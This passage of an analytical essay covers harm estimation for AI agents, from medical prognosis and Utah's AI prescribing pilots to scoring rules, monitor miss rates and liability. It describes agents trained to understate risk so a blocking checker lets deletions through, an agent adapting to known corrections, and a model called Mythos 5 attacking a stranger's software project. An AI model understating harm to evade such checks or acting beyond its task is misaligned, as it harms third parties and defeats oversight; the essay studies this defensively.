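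Optimism can have causes other than a personal stake. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* describes another study from Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill University, in which cancer researchers predicted whether other teams could repeat published experiments on mice. On average they gave a 75% chance of a statistically significant result, but none of the five replications with available results achieved one. Researchers with highly cited work were more accurate, and specialists in the topic were less accurate.

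Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont found something similar in 2000. They asked 343 Chicago doctors how long 468 terminally ill patients would live after referral to a hospice. The median prediction was 77 days and the median survival was 24, according to *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within a third of the actual survival time. Only 20% were correct, as *Predicting life expectancy with a long short-term memory recurrent neural network* also reports, and most of the rest were too optimistic.

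Doctors' predictions were less accurate when they had known the patient longer or seen the patient more recently. The doctors with the most years in practice were the most accurate. General experience seems to have helped, while closeness to the particular patient may have made doctors more hopeful. The study was observational, so long-standing patients may also have been harder to predict.

Doctors sometimes underestimate how long patients will live. The same review covers 17 studies in which clinicians predicted survival in days. Across these studies, the median prediction ranged from 86 days shorter than median survival to 93 days longer, though predictions were more often too long.

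How a question is asked may also matter. Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, asked cancer specialists to estimate, for each of 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer, how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. The estimates were well calibrated. For example, 10% of the patients died sooner than the time their doctors had estimated for the worst-off tenth. Thinking about a group of similar patients may have helped the doctors set aside their hopes for the individual patient. But these patients lived for a median of 12 months, so the study does not show that the same question would have corrected the hospice predictions.

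A newer and much larger study, *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, followed 1,833 people with advanced cancer. A doctor and a nurse made separate predictions for each patient and then agreed on a joint one. The joint predictions of whether the patient would live for days, weeks or months were right 61.9% of the time. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right in 77% of cases, but they predicted only 37% of the deaths that occurred within a week. An estimator of harm with the same pattern would look reliable to anyone who checked only its warnings, even though it missed most of the harms.

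### Objections to ethics boards

An ethics board depends on the investigator's account of the trial, and investigators are optimistic. Their optimism distorts the estimate of benefits as well as side effects. A trial that recruits too few people may produce little knowledge, although its participants have taken the risk. A board that believes a trial has a 78.8% chance of recruiting fully, when the real chance is 42.7%, may expect almost twice as much knowledge from it as it should, at least if an undersized trial would be useless. Trial registries are public, so a board can easily look up how often comparable trials recruit enough people and ask why this one should be different. It can't correct so easily for a danger that the investigator missed or left out.

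Boards also disagree with one another. Seema Shah and her co-authors asked 188 board chairs in 2004 to rate the risk of common procedures in research on children. US rules define minimal risk as no more than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. Most chairs (81%) rated a single blood draw as minimal risk, but they split on allergy skin testing: 23% chose minimal risk, 43% a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27% more than a minor increase. If a study offers a healthy child no benefit, a US board can normally approve it only if the risk is minimal. So the same skin test could go ahead at one hospital and not at another.

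Part of that disagreement is about values, but the chances that a skin test causes a rash or a severe reaction are facts, and separate boards have little reason to estimate them from scratch. With a shared table of such risks, like the military's technical tables, each board would only have to judge what is acceptable. Board chairs seem to want a resource like this. In *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, a survey of 148 US chairs, over two thirds said that additional resources such as a standard process would be mostly or very valuable. More than a third did not feel very prepared for key parts of the analysis, yet 91% thought their own board did an excellent or very good job. Nobody can check that opinion against outcomes, because boards generally record a verdict without a probability.

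The complaint that boards are slow is also partly justified. *The ethical justification for inclusion of neonates in pragmatic randomized clinical trials* argues that most boards sort studies only into minimal risk and everything else, and tend to be cautious. A study just above minimal risk therefore gets much the same review as the most dangerous one, which takes time away from the studies that need it. The article recommends a continuous risk scale. US rules already let a single experienced member review some minimal-risk research without a full meeting.

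One review of the migraine trial covers 1,000 participants, and the stopping rule then lets the monitoring committee act without reconvening the board. An outside board could similarly review a type of agent task in advance and specify what evidence of harm should halt it, since a board that takes weeks cannot review each command before the agent runs it.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Nolla Health, a New York company, runs the system through an app. An adult with mild or moderate acne answers questions and scans their face, and the system can then issue a first prescription, choosing only from approved treatments that go on the skin. The pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne, so the harm from most mistakes is limited before the system assesses anyone.

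Human checks become lighter as the pilot goes on. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For roughly the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the company instead describes a review of 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician. Each move to lighter checks requires at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

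Nolla does several jobs that a drug trial would give to different parties. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) adopts the safety protocol Nolla proposed. Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, said the company submits monthly reports on patient numbers and "any outcomes they've observed".

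The state keeps some independent controls. It can refuse to let the pilot advance, auditors it has vetted can receive anonymised data, and Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm. The FDA's role is less clear. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the system is a medical device that needs the agency's review, since a state can waive only its own rules.

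The early checks should reveal common faults. If the system chose badly for 5% of patients, the first 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one such case, which a physician could then correct. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. But an agreement rate counts every disagreement equally. Five disagreements in 100 meet the 95% target whether they concern the strength of a cream or a cream that is unsafe in pregnancy.

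Rare harms are much harder to detect. Physicians can correct the system's mistakes before they affect the first 100 patients, so those patients' outcomes are weak evidence of how the system would do alone. That leaves about 500 patients before reviews of every case end. If none of them is seriously harmed, the rule of three shows only that the rate of serious harm is probably below 0.6%. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the pilot would still get through those 500 patients without a serious event about 61% of the time, and could then move to lighter checks.

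Physicians review more cases in Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. They check its output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But the pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression. If each patient renewed one drug, physicians would review an average of about 6.5 patients per drug, too few to reveal even a fairly common problem with a particular drug.

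The company says that once the acne pilot moves to sampling, physicians will still see every case in which somebody reports a side effect. The sample therefore matters most for mistakes that patients do not notice, such as a skin cancer that the system takes for acne. If that happened to five of the next 5,000 patients, a 10% sample would miss all five 59% of the time. Even when the sample includes one, a physician who sees only the same photographs and answers as the system may make the same mistake.

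## Testing estimates against what happened

Utah decides when to relax checks on its acne pilot partly by how often physicians agree with the system, but the two can agree and both be wrong. Checking whether estimates are accurate requires recording them beforehand and comparing them with what happened. The US military had never done this systematically with its casualty estimates.

### Calibration and discrimination

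An estimator can be well calibrated without discriminating well, or the reverse. It is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the events it gives a 10% chance happen. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the cases that end in harm than to the cases that don't.

Suppose a company has 100 snapshots and 12 of them are in use. These include 4 of the 80 snapshots that nobody has opened for a year and 8 of the 20 that somebody has opened more recently. An insurer knows only the overall rate, while an engineer knows the rate for each group. An agent can tell the groups apart but is too confident that deletion is safe.

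| Estimator | Estimate for the 80 unopened | Estimate for the 20 opened | Number in use, as predicted | Pairs ranked correctly | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 12% | 12% | 12 | 50% | 0.106 | 0.367 |
| Engineer | 5% | 40% | 12 | 77% | 0.086 | 0.293 |
| Agent | 1% | 10% | 2.8 | 77% | 0.105 | 0.389 |

The column on pairs measures discrimination, or how often the estimator gave a higher risk to a snapshot in use than to an unused one. It covers every such pair, and a tie counts as half.

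The insurer is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone choose which snapshots to delete. The agent ranks the snapshots by risk as well as the engineer does, but it underestimates how many are in use, expecting fewer than 3. Someone with records of past outcomes could correct for this by reading the agent's 1% as 5% and its 10% as 40%. The insurer would need more facts to tell the snapshots apart.

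The engineer's Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between estimates and results, is

(4 × 0.95² + 76 × 0.05² + 8 × 0.6² + 12 × 0.4²) / 100 = 0.086.

The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the estimator gave to what actually happened. For the engineer, that is

(4 × 3.00 + 76 × 0.051 + 8 × 0.92 + 12 × 0.51) / 100 = 0.293.

Lower is better on both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and both reward honest estimates. But a single score may not show what is wrong with an estimator. The insurer and the agent have almost the same Brier score even though their faults are opposite.

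### One confident error about a rare disaster

The choice of score matters more when harm is rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 deletions and one causes a loss. A cautious estimator had put each deletion's risk at 1 in 1,000, and a reckless one had put it at 1 in 1,000,000.

| Estimate for each deletion | Brier score | Log penalty from 999 harmless deletions | Log penalty from the loss | Logarithmic score |
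|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 0.0079 |
| One in a million | 0.0010 | 0.001 | 13.8 | 0.0138 |

The Brier scores are nearly equal, although one estimate was a thousand times the other. The reckless estimator does much worse on the logarithmic score, and more than 99.9% of its penalty comes from the single loss. Its penalty would have been infinite if it had put the risk at exactly zero.

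The logarithmic score suits harms that are dangerous to underestimate, but its results depend on luck. If each deletion has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 deletions cause none, and an estimator who understated the risk then scores better than one who estimated it correctly.

Neither score reflects how much a mistake would cost. For the $50,000 snapshot, both estimates are below the break-even probability of 0.4%, so both lead to deletion. If the possible loss were $50 million, the break-even probability would fall to four in a million, and only the reckless estimate would be low enough to justify the deletion.

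### Too few harms to count

If each deletion has a probability p of causing a loss, the chance of no loss in n deletions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since ln 20 is about 3, and the rule of three uses that value as the upper bound on the loss rate. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 deletions without a loss. If one loss occurs, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and supporting the claim takes about 4,700 deletions.

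An agent that deletes ten snapshots a night would take ten months to reach 3,000, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. If the finance team restores a snapshot every December, 3,000 clean deletions between February and November are weak evidence about the risk.

It takes fewer cases to detect a large error than a small one. If an agent estimates the risk of loss at 0.1% per deletion and the real risk is 2%, 150 deletions will cause three losses on average, compared with 0.15 under the agent's estimate.

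A miss rate estimated from few cases is also imprecise. Anthropic reported a 17% miss rate for Claude Code's auto mode, which corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 dangerous actions. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, is roughly 9% to 30%. If each deletion has a 2% chance of losing $50,000, misses would cost an average of about $90 per deletion at the low end of that range and $300 at the high end. The false-alarm rate of 0.4% is much more precise, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%, because it comes from 10,000 actions.

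The set of dangerous actions is small because it includes only those that Claude attempted in real sessions and that somebody captured and labeled. Measuring a miss rate of about 17% to within three percentage points would take about 600 such cases. The interval also doesn't account for the dangerous actions that no employee noticed, which are absent from the set and which a classifier may be more likely to miss too.

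Improvement is also hard to detect with such a small set. Suppose a new version of the classifier catches four of the nine actions the old one missed and still catches everything the old one caught. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, all four would still go in the same direction 12.5% of the time.

### Actions that never ran

When a checker blocks an action, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm, so the estimate that led to the block can't be scored. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Estimates that are too high can go unnoticed as a result, while estimates that are too low eventually lead to visible losses. Suppose a checker gives 100 deletions a 10% risk each and blocks them all, but the real risk is 0.1%. If each deletion was worth $150 on average, the blocks cost the operator $15,000 without leaving any record of a mistake.

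Selective labels can also make a risk look too small. Suppose 20 of 1,000 similar-looking snapshots are in use, and employees recognise 17 of those and refuse to delete them. The agent deletes the other 983, and three of those deletions cause a loss, a rate of 0.3%. A model trained on these results would estimate a risk just low enough to make such deletions worthwhile. If the operator then replaced the employees with the model, the loss rate would rise to 2%, and each deletion would lose $800 on average.

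There are several ways to find out about blocked actions, but each depends on an assumption:

- An operator can run the action in a simulation. This assumes that the simulation contains whatever the action would damage. A copy of the storage system won't include the finance team.
- An operator can count near misses, such as deletions where a backup saved the data. This assumes a known ratio of near misses to losses. Forty near misses imply four losses if one in ten normally ends badly, but only 0.4 if one in a hundred does. The count can also rise because staff have become better at reporting.
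- Experts can grade the blocked actions again. This assumes that they can recognise the danger and that the original verdict doesn't influence them. Hiding the verdict helps, as does mixing in allowed actions with known results to see how accurate the experts are.
- An operator can let a random sample of blocked actions go ahead. This needs the fewest assumptions but accepts real harm. Releasing ten deletions that each had a 10% chance of losing $50,000 would cost $50,000 on average, so the method suits only mild harms.

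For a snapshot, an easier test is to take it offline for a month and see whether anyone complains. That would reveal weekly use but would probably miss a restore that happens once a year.

Researchers can also use simulation to find out what would have happened under choices that nobody made. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is doing this with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on, as many times as they like, so they observe the full range of results under each choice. They mainly want to know how much worse AI systems do on questions about causes than on ordinary forecasting questions. They hope that this difference is similar in the real world, even though a game is easier to forecast.

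### Grading severity

Somebody has to judge how bad a harm was even after it has occurred. Anthropic gave its grading model a scale for real Claude Code sessions on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

If a severity scale only ranks harms, nobody should multiply its grades by probabilities. A 10% chance of a harm graded 7 gives 0.7, and a 1% chance of a harm graded 10 gives 0.1, so the first looks like the greater risk. But if the losses are $50,000 and $50 million, the expected losses are $5,000 and $500,000, which reverses the order.

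Grading errors also have a large effect when serious harm is rare. If Anthropic's grader wrongly found serious unrequested harm in 2% of the flagged auto-mode sessions that had none, most of the 2.4% it counted would be mistakes. These errors would affect the manual sessions too, so they would not explain why the manual rate was higher. But if the grader wrongly accepted the same actions as the classifier, it would miss the harms the classifier let through and make auto mode look safer than it is.

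When a harm results in a bill, the bill is better evidence of the harm's size than a person's grade. An estimator could state in advance a range that it is 90% sure will contain the cost of a loss, such as $10,000 to $100,000. After enough losses, anyone can check whether about nine in ten of the costs fell within the stated ranges. People would still have to grade harms that don't result in a bill, such as lost privacy.

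### AI forecasts of public events

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people do. Much of the evidence comes from Metaculus, a website where people and automated forecasters (bots) give probabilities for future events. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). On 20 August, before the contest ended, a bot led with 660.6 points and a person was second with 620.6 (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). AI forecasters held five of the top ten places at that point.

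Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

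Metaculus bases its points on the logarithmic score, multiplied by 100. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 0.26 points roughly corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of 50.13% instead of 50%, and a lead of 20 points to giving it about 61% instead of 50%.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Wilson ranked everyone in one table, and professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

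*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores from another test, ForecastBench, on which a perfect forecaster would score 100 and somebody who always said 50% would score 50. The best specialised AI systems score 68.8, a typical superforecaster (somebody with an exceptional forecasting record) scores 68.9, and ordinary people average 62.8. The superforecaster's score is equivalent to assigning a probability of 68.9% to the correct answer every time, a Brier score of about 0.097.

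The ForecastBench comparison is less direct than the Metaculus one because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now. The organisers adjust for differences in difficulty but acknowledge that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

### From public events to an agent's side effects

Forecasting skill may help with harm estimates, because both forecasting and estimating harm require finding similar past events and adjusting for the details of the case. An agent can also do this for every action, whereas a team of superforecasters would need weeks and thousands of dollars for one problem.

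However, an estimate of harm answers a conditional question, such as whether somebody will lose data if the agent deletes the snapshot. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander talked to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters.

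A correct answer to a conditional question can also mislead. In Alexander's example, a bad economy may help the Democrats win an election and then continue after it. A forecaster could rightly say that a Democratic win makes a bad economy more likely, even though the win would not cause it. Records of deletions can mislead in the same way. If employees mostly delete snapshots that they know nobody needs, losses after deletion will be rare, but that is weak evidence that a snapshot an agent picks by age is safe to delete. Alexander suggests asking an AI forecaster about many combinations of background conditions, so that it compares cases that differ only in the choice. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to work through but feasible for a machine. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

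The probabilities are also much smaller. If the true risk is 0.4% and a forecaster always says 0.1%, the expected penalty is about 0.25 Metaculus points per question. The gap between the professionals and the bots was about the same size, and it was far too small to distinguish from chance. A forecaster could do very well in such contests and still underestimate rare harms by a factor of four.

The bots that win contests are also usually specialised systems, which Alexander estimates are about six months ahead of general models such as ChatGPT and Claude. An agent in the middle of a task is more like a general model answering quickly. Unlike a contest bot, it also has a plan that a high estimate of harm would interrupt. Agents have also often been overconfident in predictions about their own work.

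Past frequencies may also be a poor guide, because agents and the tasks people give them change quickly. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one.

An operator can avoid some of these difficulties by asking a simpler question, such as whether anybody will read the snapshot in the next 30 days if it stays where it is. The answer doesn't depend on what would happen after a deletion, and the operator can check it in the access log when the 30 days are over. The operator could ask this about thousands of snapshots without deleting any of them, which also removes the selective labels problem. The log shows only use, though, so somebody still has to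 judge how often a person who uses a snapshot would suffer a loss without it.

### Combining estimates

If no single estimator is accurate enough, an operator can combine several. Suppose two estimators each put a dollar figure on the expected harm of a deletion. Each is right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of $200. If their errors have a correlation of r, the average of their figures has a standard deviation of

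$200 × √((1 + r) / 2).

The table compares averaging with using the higher, more pessimistic figure. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Method | Correlation of errors | Average overestimate of harm | Typical error | Chance of underestimating harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One estimator | – | $0 | $200 | 50% |
| Average of two | 0 | $0 | $141 | 50% |
| Average of two | 0.8 | $0 | $190 | 50% |
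| Higher of two | 0 | $113 | $200 | 25% |
| Higher of two | 0.8 | $50 | $200 | 40% |

Suppose a single estimate has a typical error of $200. Averaging two estimates with independent errors cuts that by 29%, to $141, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it by only 5%. Even averaging ten estimates with that correlation leaves a typical error of $181, which is larger than the error from two independent estimates.

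Using the higher figure is no more accurate than relying on one estimator. It makes underestimates less common but overestimates more common. Suppose the errors are independent, and some proposed deletions would gain $100 while others would lose $100. An operator who uses the average approves 76% of the profitable deletions and 24% of the unprofitable ones. An operator who uses the higher figure approves 48% of the profitable deletions and 10% of the unprofitable ones.

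An operator who wants that much caution can do better by averaging the estimates and adding an explicit safety margin. If the operator requires a profit of at least $85 based on the average, it still approves only 10% of the unprofitable deletions but approves 54% of the profitable ones. The margin is also visible and adjustable, whereas the caution built into a pessimistic rule grows with the number of estimators. With ten independent estimators, the highest estimate would overstate the harm by $308 on average, and an operator using it would approve only 2.5% of the deletions that gain $100.

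Adding estimators helps only if they are good enough. Wilson reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, but a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. Teams of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of ten. Choosing the best ten requires scoring the bots on questions with known answers, which is harder for rare harms than for elections.

Averaging can also hide a warning, as it did with the three theories about the snapshot. If nine estimators put the risk at 0.1% and a tenth estimator, having seen the finance team's calendar, puts it at 2%, the average is 0.29%, which is low enough to allow the deletion. An operator who saw the separate figures could take a few minutes to ask the tenth estimator why its figure was twenty times higher than the others.

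## Conflicts of interest and the use of outside assessors

Averaging ten estimates does little good if all ten estimators gain from a low figure, because their errors then lean the same way.

Rewarding an agent for finished tasks during training can teach it to give low risk estimates, even if nobody intends this. Suppose software blocks every deletion with an estimated risk above 0.4%, and a training run rewards the agent for freeing space. If the agent estimates the risk of deleting a snapshot at 2%, the software blocks the deletion and the agent gets no reward. If it estimates the same risk at 0.3%, it can delete the snapshot and get the reward, so training strengthens whatever habits of thought produced the lower estimate.

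An operator gains when it keeps the benefit of an agent's action and third parties bear the harm. The developer also has a reason to want fewer interruptions from the agent, because customers notice them sooner than missed dangers.

Other parties gain from a high estimate. Suppose that blame for a harmful deletion is as bad for a reviewer as losing $5,000, and credit for a safe one is as good as gaining $1. Her break-even probability of harm is about 0.02%, a twentieth of the company's 0.4%. She will refuse many deletions that the company would want, and nobody will find out that they would have been safe. A firm that sells monitoring software also has a reason to make agents look dangerous.

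### What a biased expert can convey

An estimate from an interested party can still be informative, and economists have worked out how informative. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), an expert knows something that a decision-maker does not, and sends a message that is free to send and that nobody can check. The decision-maker then chooses an action that affects them both.

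Suppose the harm from a clean-up job is a number m, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows m. The operator chooses a level of protection y, such as how much to back up before the job starts. The operator loses (y − m)², so its best choice is y = m. Backups slow the agent down, so the agent prefers slightly less protection and loses (y − m + b)², where b is its bias.

Exact reports cannot survive in this setting. With a bias of 0.05 and a harm of 0.60, an agent that expected the operator to believe it would report 0.55. An operator who knew this would add 0.05 to every report, the agent would then report 0.50, and so on. Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium the expert conveys only which of several intervals the truth lies in. With these losses, the number of intervals N can be no larger than the biggest whole number for which

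2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.05 the left side is 0.6 with three intervals and 1.2 with four, so the agent can give at most three distinguishable grades. "Low" covers harms from 0 to 0.533, "medium" covers those up to 0.867, and "high" covers the rest. The operator sets protection at the midpoint of the reported interval. When the harm is 0.533, the agent prefers protection of 0.483, which is equally far from the operator's responses to "low" (0.267) and "medium" (0.7), so it gains nothing by reporting "low" instead of "medium".

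When someone who gains from low figures reports the harm, a grade of "low" covers more than half the scale, while "high" covers only the top 13%. With a bias of 0.25 or more, a single grade covers the whole scale, so the operator learns nothing from the report.

Wouter Dessein asked in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) whether the decision-maker should then hand over the decision instead of seeking advice. An agent that decides for itself uses everything it knows but always sets protection too low by b, so the operator's loss is b². The table gives the operator's average loss under each arrangement, assuming the most informative reports possible.

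| Agent's bias | Grades of report | Ask the agent, then decide | Let the agent decide | Ignore the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0833 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0833 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | None | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |

In this case, delegating the decision is better until the bias reaches about 0.29. Dessein finds more generally that a decision-maker should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is small compared with her uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off unless the conflict is extreme, which raises doubts about approval prompts, since they give the user a veto.

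A limit set in advance does better than a veto in this example. If the operator lets the agent choose any level of protection above a fixed minimum, the best minimum equals the bias. With a bias of 0.25, this minimum cuts the operator's average loss from 0.0625 to 0.0417.

A similar limit on trust applies to the snapshot, although that choice is yes-or-no. Suppose the operator knows only that the chance somebody needs the snapshot is between 0 and 5%, with every value equally likely. The agent knows the true chance, but its training makes it act as though deletion were worth $350 instead of $200, so it recommends deletion whenever the chance is below 0.7%. When it does, the chance averages 0.35%, below the break-even chance of 0.4%, and the operator should follow the advice. If the agent acted as though deletion were worth $700, the average would be 0.7% and the operator should ignore the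 advice.

### Does a trained model fit these assumptions?

Legal scholars have started to apply this kind of economics to AI. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) treats delegating to an AI agent as a principal-agent problem, in which somebody delegates work to a better-informed party whose interests may differ. He doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make decisions at great speed and scale, in ways people cannot interpret.

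Crawford and Sobel's expert anticipates how the decision-maker will correct a report and biases it further to compensate. A model whose developer has stopped training it does not automatically adapt in this way, which helps the operator. If the operator finds from past records that the model understates harm by 0.05, software can add 0.05 to each estimate and recover the detail that a human expert would have hidden. This stops working if the developer later trains the model on which of its plans passed the corrected check, or if the agent reads about the correction in its instructions. An operator who relies on a correction should keep it out of both the training and the instructions.

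Unlike the economic expert, who knows the truth and misreports it, a model may believe its own low estimate. When Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, every kind of invalid argument that researchers found in its answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the bias has distorted the agent's beliefs, it may have no accurate private estimate to extract. This also weakens Dessein's case for delegation, which depends on the expert knowing more than the person who hands over the decision.

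The operator also has to know how large the bias is. Mythos 5's bias grew as it worked, so a correction that is large enough for an agent's tenth action may be too small for its hundredth.

A trained model may also have reason not to misreport, since developers penalise false statements. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers experts who are penalised for misreporting. They still exaggerate in their preferred direction, and however large the penalty, some of those whose information lies at the favourable end send identical reports. For an agent that gains from low estimates, this suggests that honesty training should make reports more informative but leave the lowest ones hard to tell apart.

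An older approach, which the same paper traces to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, assumes that experts can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Silence is then evidence, so if an agent could attach the access log to its request but does not, the operator should suspect that the log contains something unfavourable. The operator can also have ordinary software collect many facts about computers, including the log, so that the agent cannot select what to show.

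### Paying for accuracy

Rewarding the estimator for accuracy is a hard way to correct a conflict of interest, because nobody can score a forecast of what a deletion would do unless the deletion happens, and the forecast helps determine whether it happens.

Suppose software blocks any deletion whose estimated risk is above 0.4%. The estimator earns one point for each deletion that runs, minus the squared error of its risk estimate, and nothing for a blocked deletion. If the true risk is 2%, an honest estimate earns zero because the deletion is blocked, while an estimate of 0.3% lets it run and earns an average of 0.98 points. If the point is removed and only the penalty remains, the estimator can get a perfect score by blocking every deletion.

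Choosing among several options raises the same problem. Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of freeing the space, plan B has a 5% chance, and the operator always picks the plan with the higher stated chance. If the expert is honest, the operator picks A and she receives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If she claims that A has only a 4% chance, the operator picks B and her average penalty falls to 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy therefore prefers the worse plan, because its outcome is easier to predict.

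*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) proves that no scoring rule that treats success and failure symmetrically gives the expert good incentives when the decision-maker always takes the option with the highest stated chance of success. Some asymmetric rules do work for a single expert, such as one that adds a point to her score whenever the chosen plan succeeds. The expert then averages 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 points if the operator picks A, and only 0.0025 if he picks B. This gives her a stake in success, so it suits an estimator whose idea of success includes avoiding harm to others.

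The solution does not work in a decision market, where many people trade on what would happen under each option. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Yiling Chen, Ian Kash, Mike Ruberry and Victor Shnayder, 2011) offers a different remedy. The decision-maker chooses at random, giving every option at least a small chance, then divides each forecaster's score by the probability of the option chosen. The extra weight on unlikely options exactly offsets how rarely they are chosen, so a forecaster cannot improve her expected score by influencing the choice.

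For the snapshot, the operator would release 1% of blocked deletions at random and multiply the scores on those by 100. The honest report of 2% now earns an average of 0.9804 points, slightly more than the 0.9801 for the false report of 0.3%. Each deletion at 2% risk loses $800 on average, so releasing 1% of them costs an average of $8 per blocked deletion. That might be tolerable for snapshots, but nobody should randomly release blocked actions that could kill people.

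The margin of 0.0003 points is also a weakness. If the estimator gained even $1 from getting the deletion approved, a point would have to be worth about $3,500 to outweigh it. So when harms are rare, rewards for accuracy do little to offset another interest. It is better to remove that interest, as the disinterested predictor is meant to do, or to have somebody else make the estimate.

The operator can avoid the lottery by scoring the estimator on whether anyone opens the snapshot in the 30 days before the deletion. The access log will show this whatever the decision.

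### Making the operator pay for other people's losses

Liability changes the operator's incentives directly. If the law makes an operator pay a customer's full $50,000 loss instead of $5,000, the operator's private break-even probability of harm falls from 4% to 0.4%, and it has the same reason as everyone else to want an accurate estimate.

This requires the customer to collect payment. If only one loss in four leads to payment, the operator's expected bill is $12,500 per loss and its break-even probability is 1.6%. A small company with only $10,000 cannot pay more than that, whatever a court orders, so its break-even probability is 2%. A court could in principle order the operator to pay four times the damage to make up for the losses that go unpaid, but an operator without the money still couldn't pay.

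People harmed by AI agents may fail to win compensation. According to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, a claimant generally has to identify a harm, show who was responsible, and prove that reasonable care would have prevented it. Lost privacy and lost job opportunities are difficult to value in money. Responsibility is hard to trace because the model, the software around it and the tools may come from different companies, and somebody who received a harmful message may never learn that an agent sent it. When a system is unpredictable, it is also hard to prove that reasonable care would have prevented the harm.

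Proving carelessness requires an estimate of harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. By this test, an operator who skipped a $20 enquiry about a snapshot with a 2% chance of a $50,000 loss was negligent, because the expected harm was $1,000. If the chance was 0.01%, the expected harm was $5, and skipping the enquiry was reasonable. But a written estimate of 2% would be the customer's best evidence in court. An operator who fears lawsuits may prefer that its agent record no estimate, unless the law treats a missing estimate as a failure of care too.

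Strict liability avoids that dispute, since the operator pays even if it was careful, but it doesn't settle whether the operator is the one who should pay. An operator cannot easily fix an agent whose developer trained it to underestimate harm. Interface proposes five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at the lowest two, and liability would shift towards developers as users lose control. The proposal is based on British law on self-driving vehicles, under which the person in the car is not criminally liable for how it drives itself. Insurers pay victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the accident.

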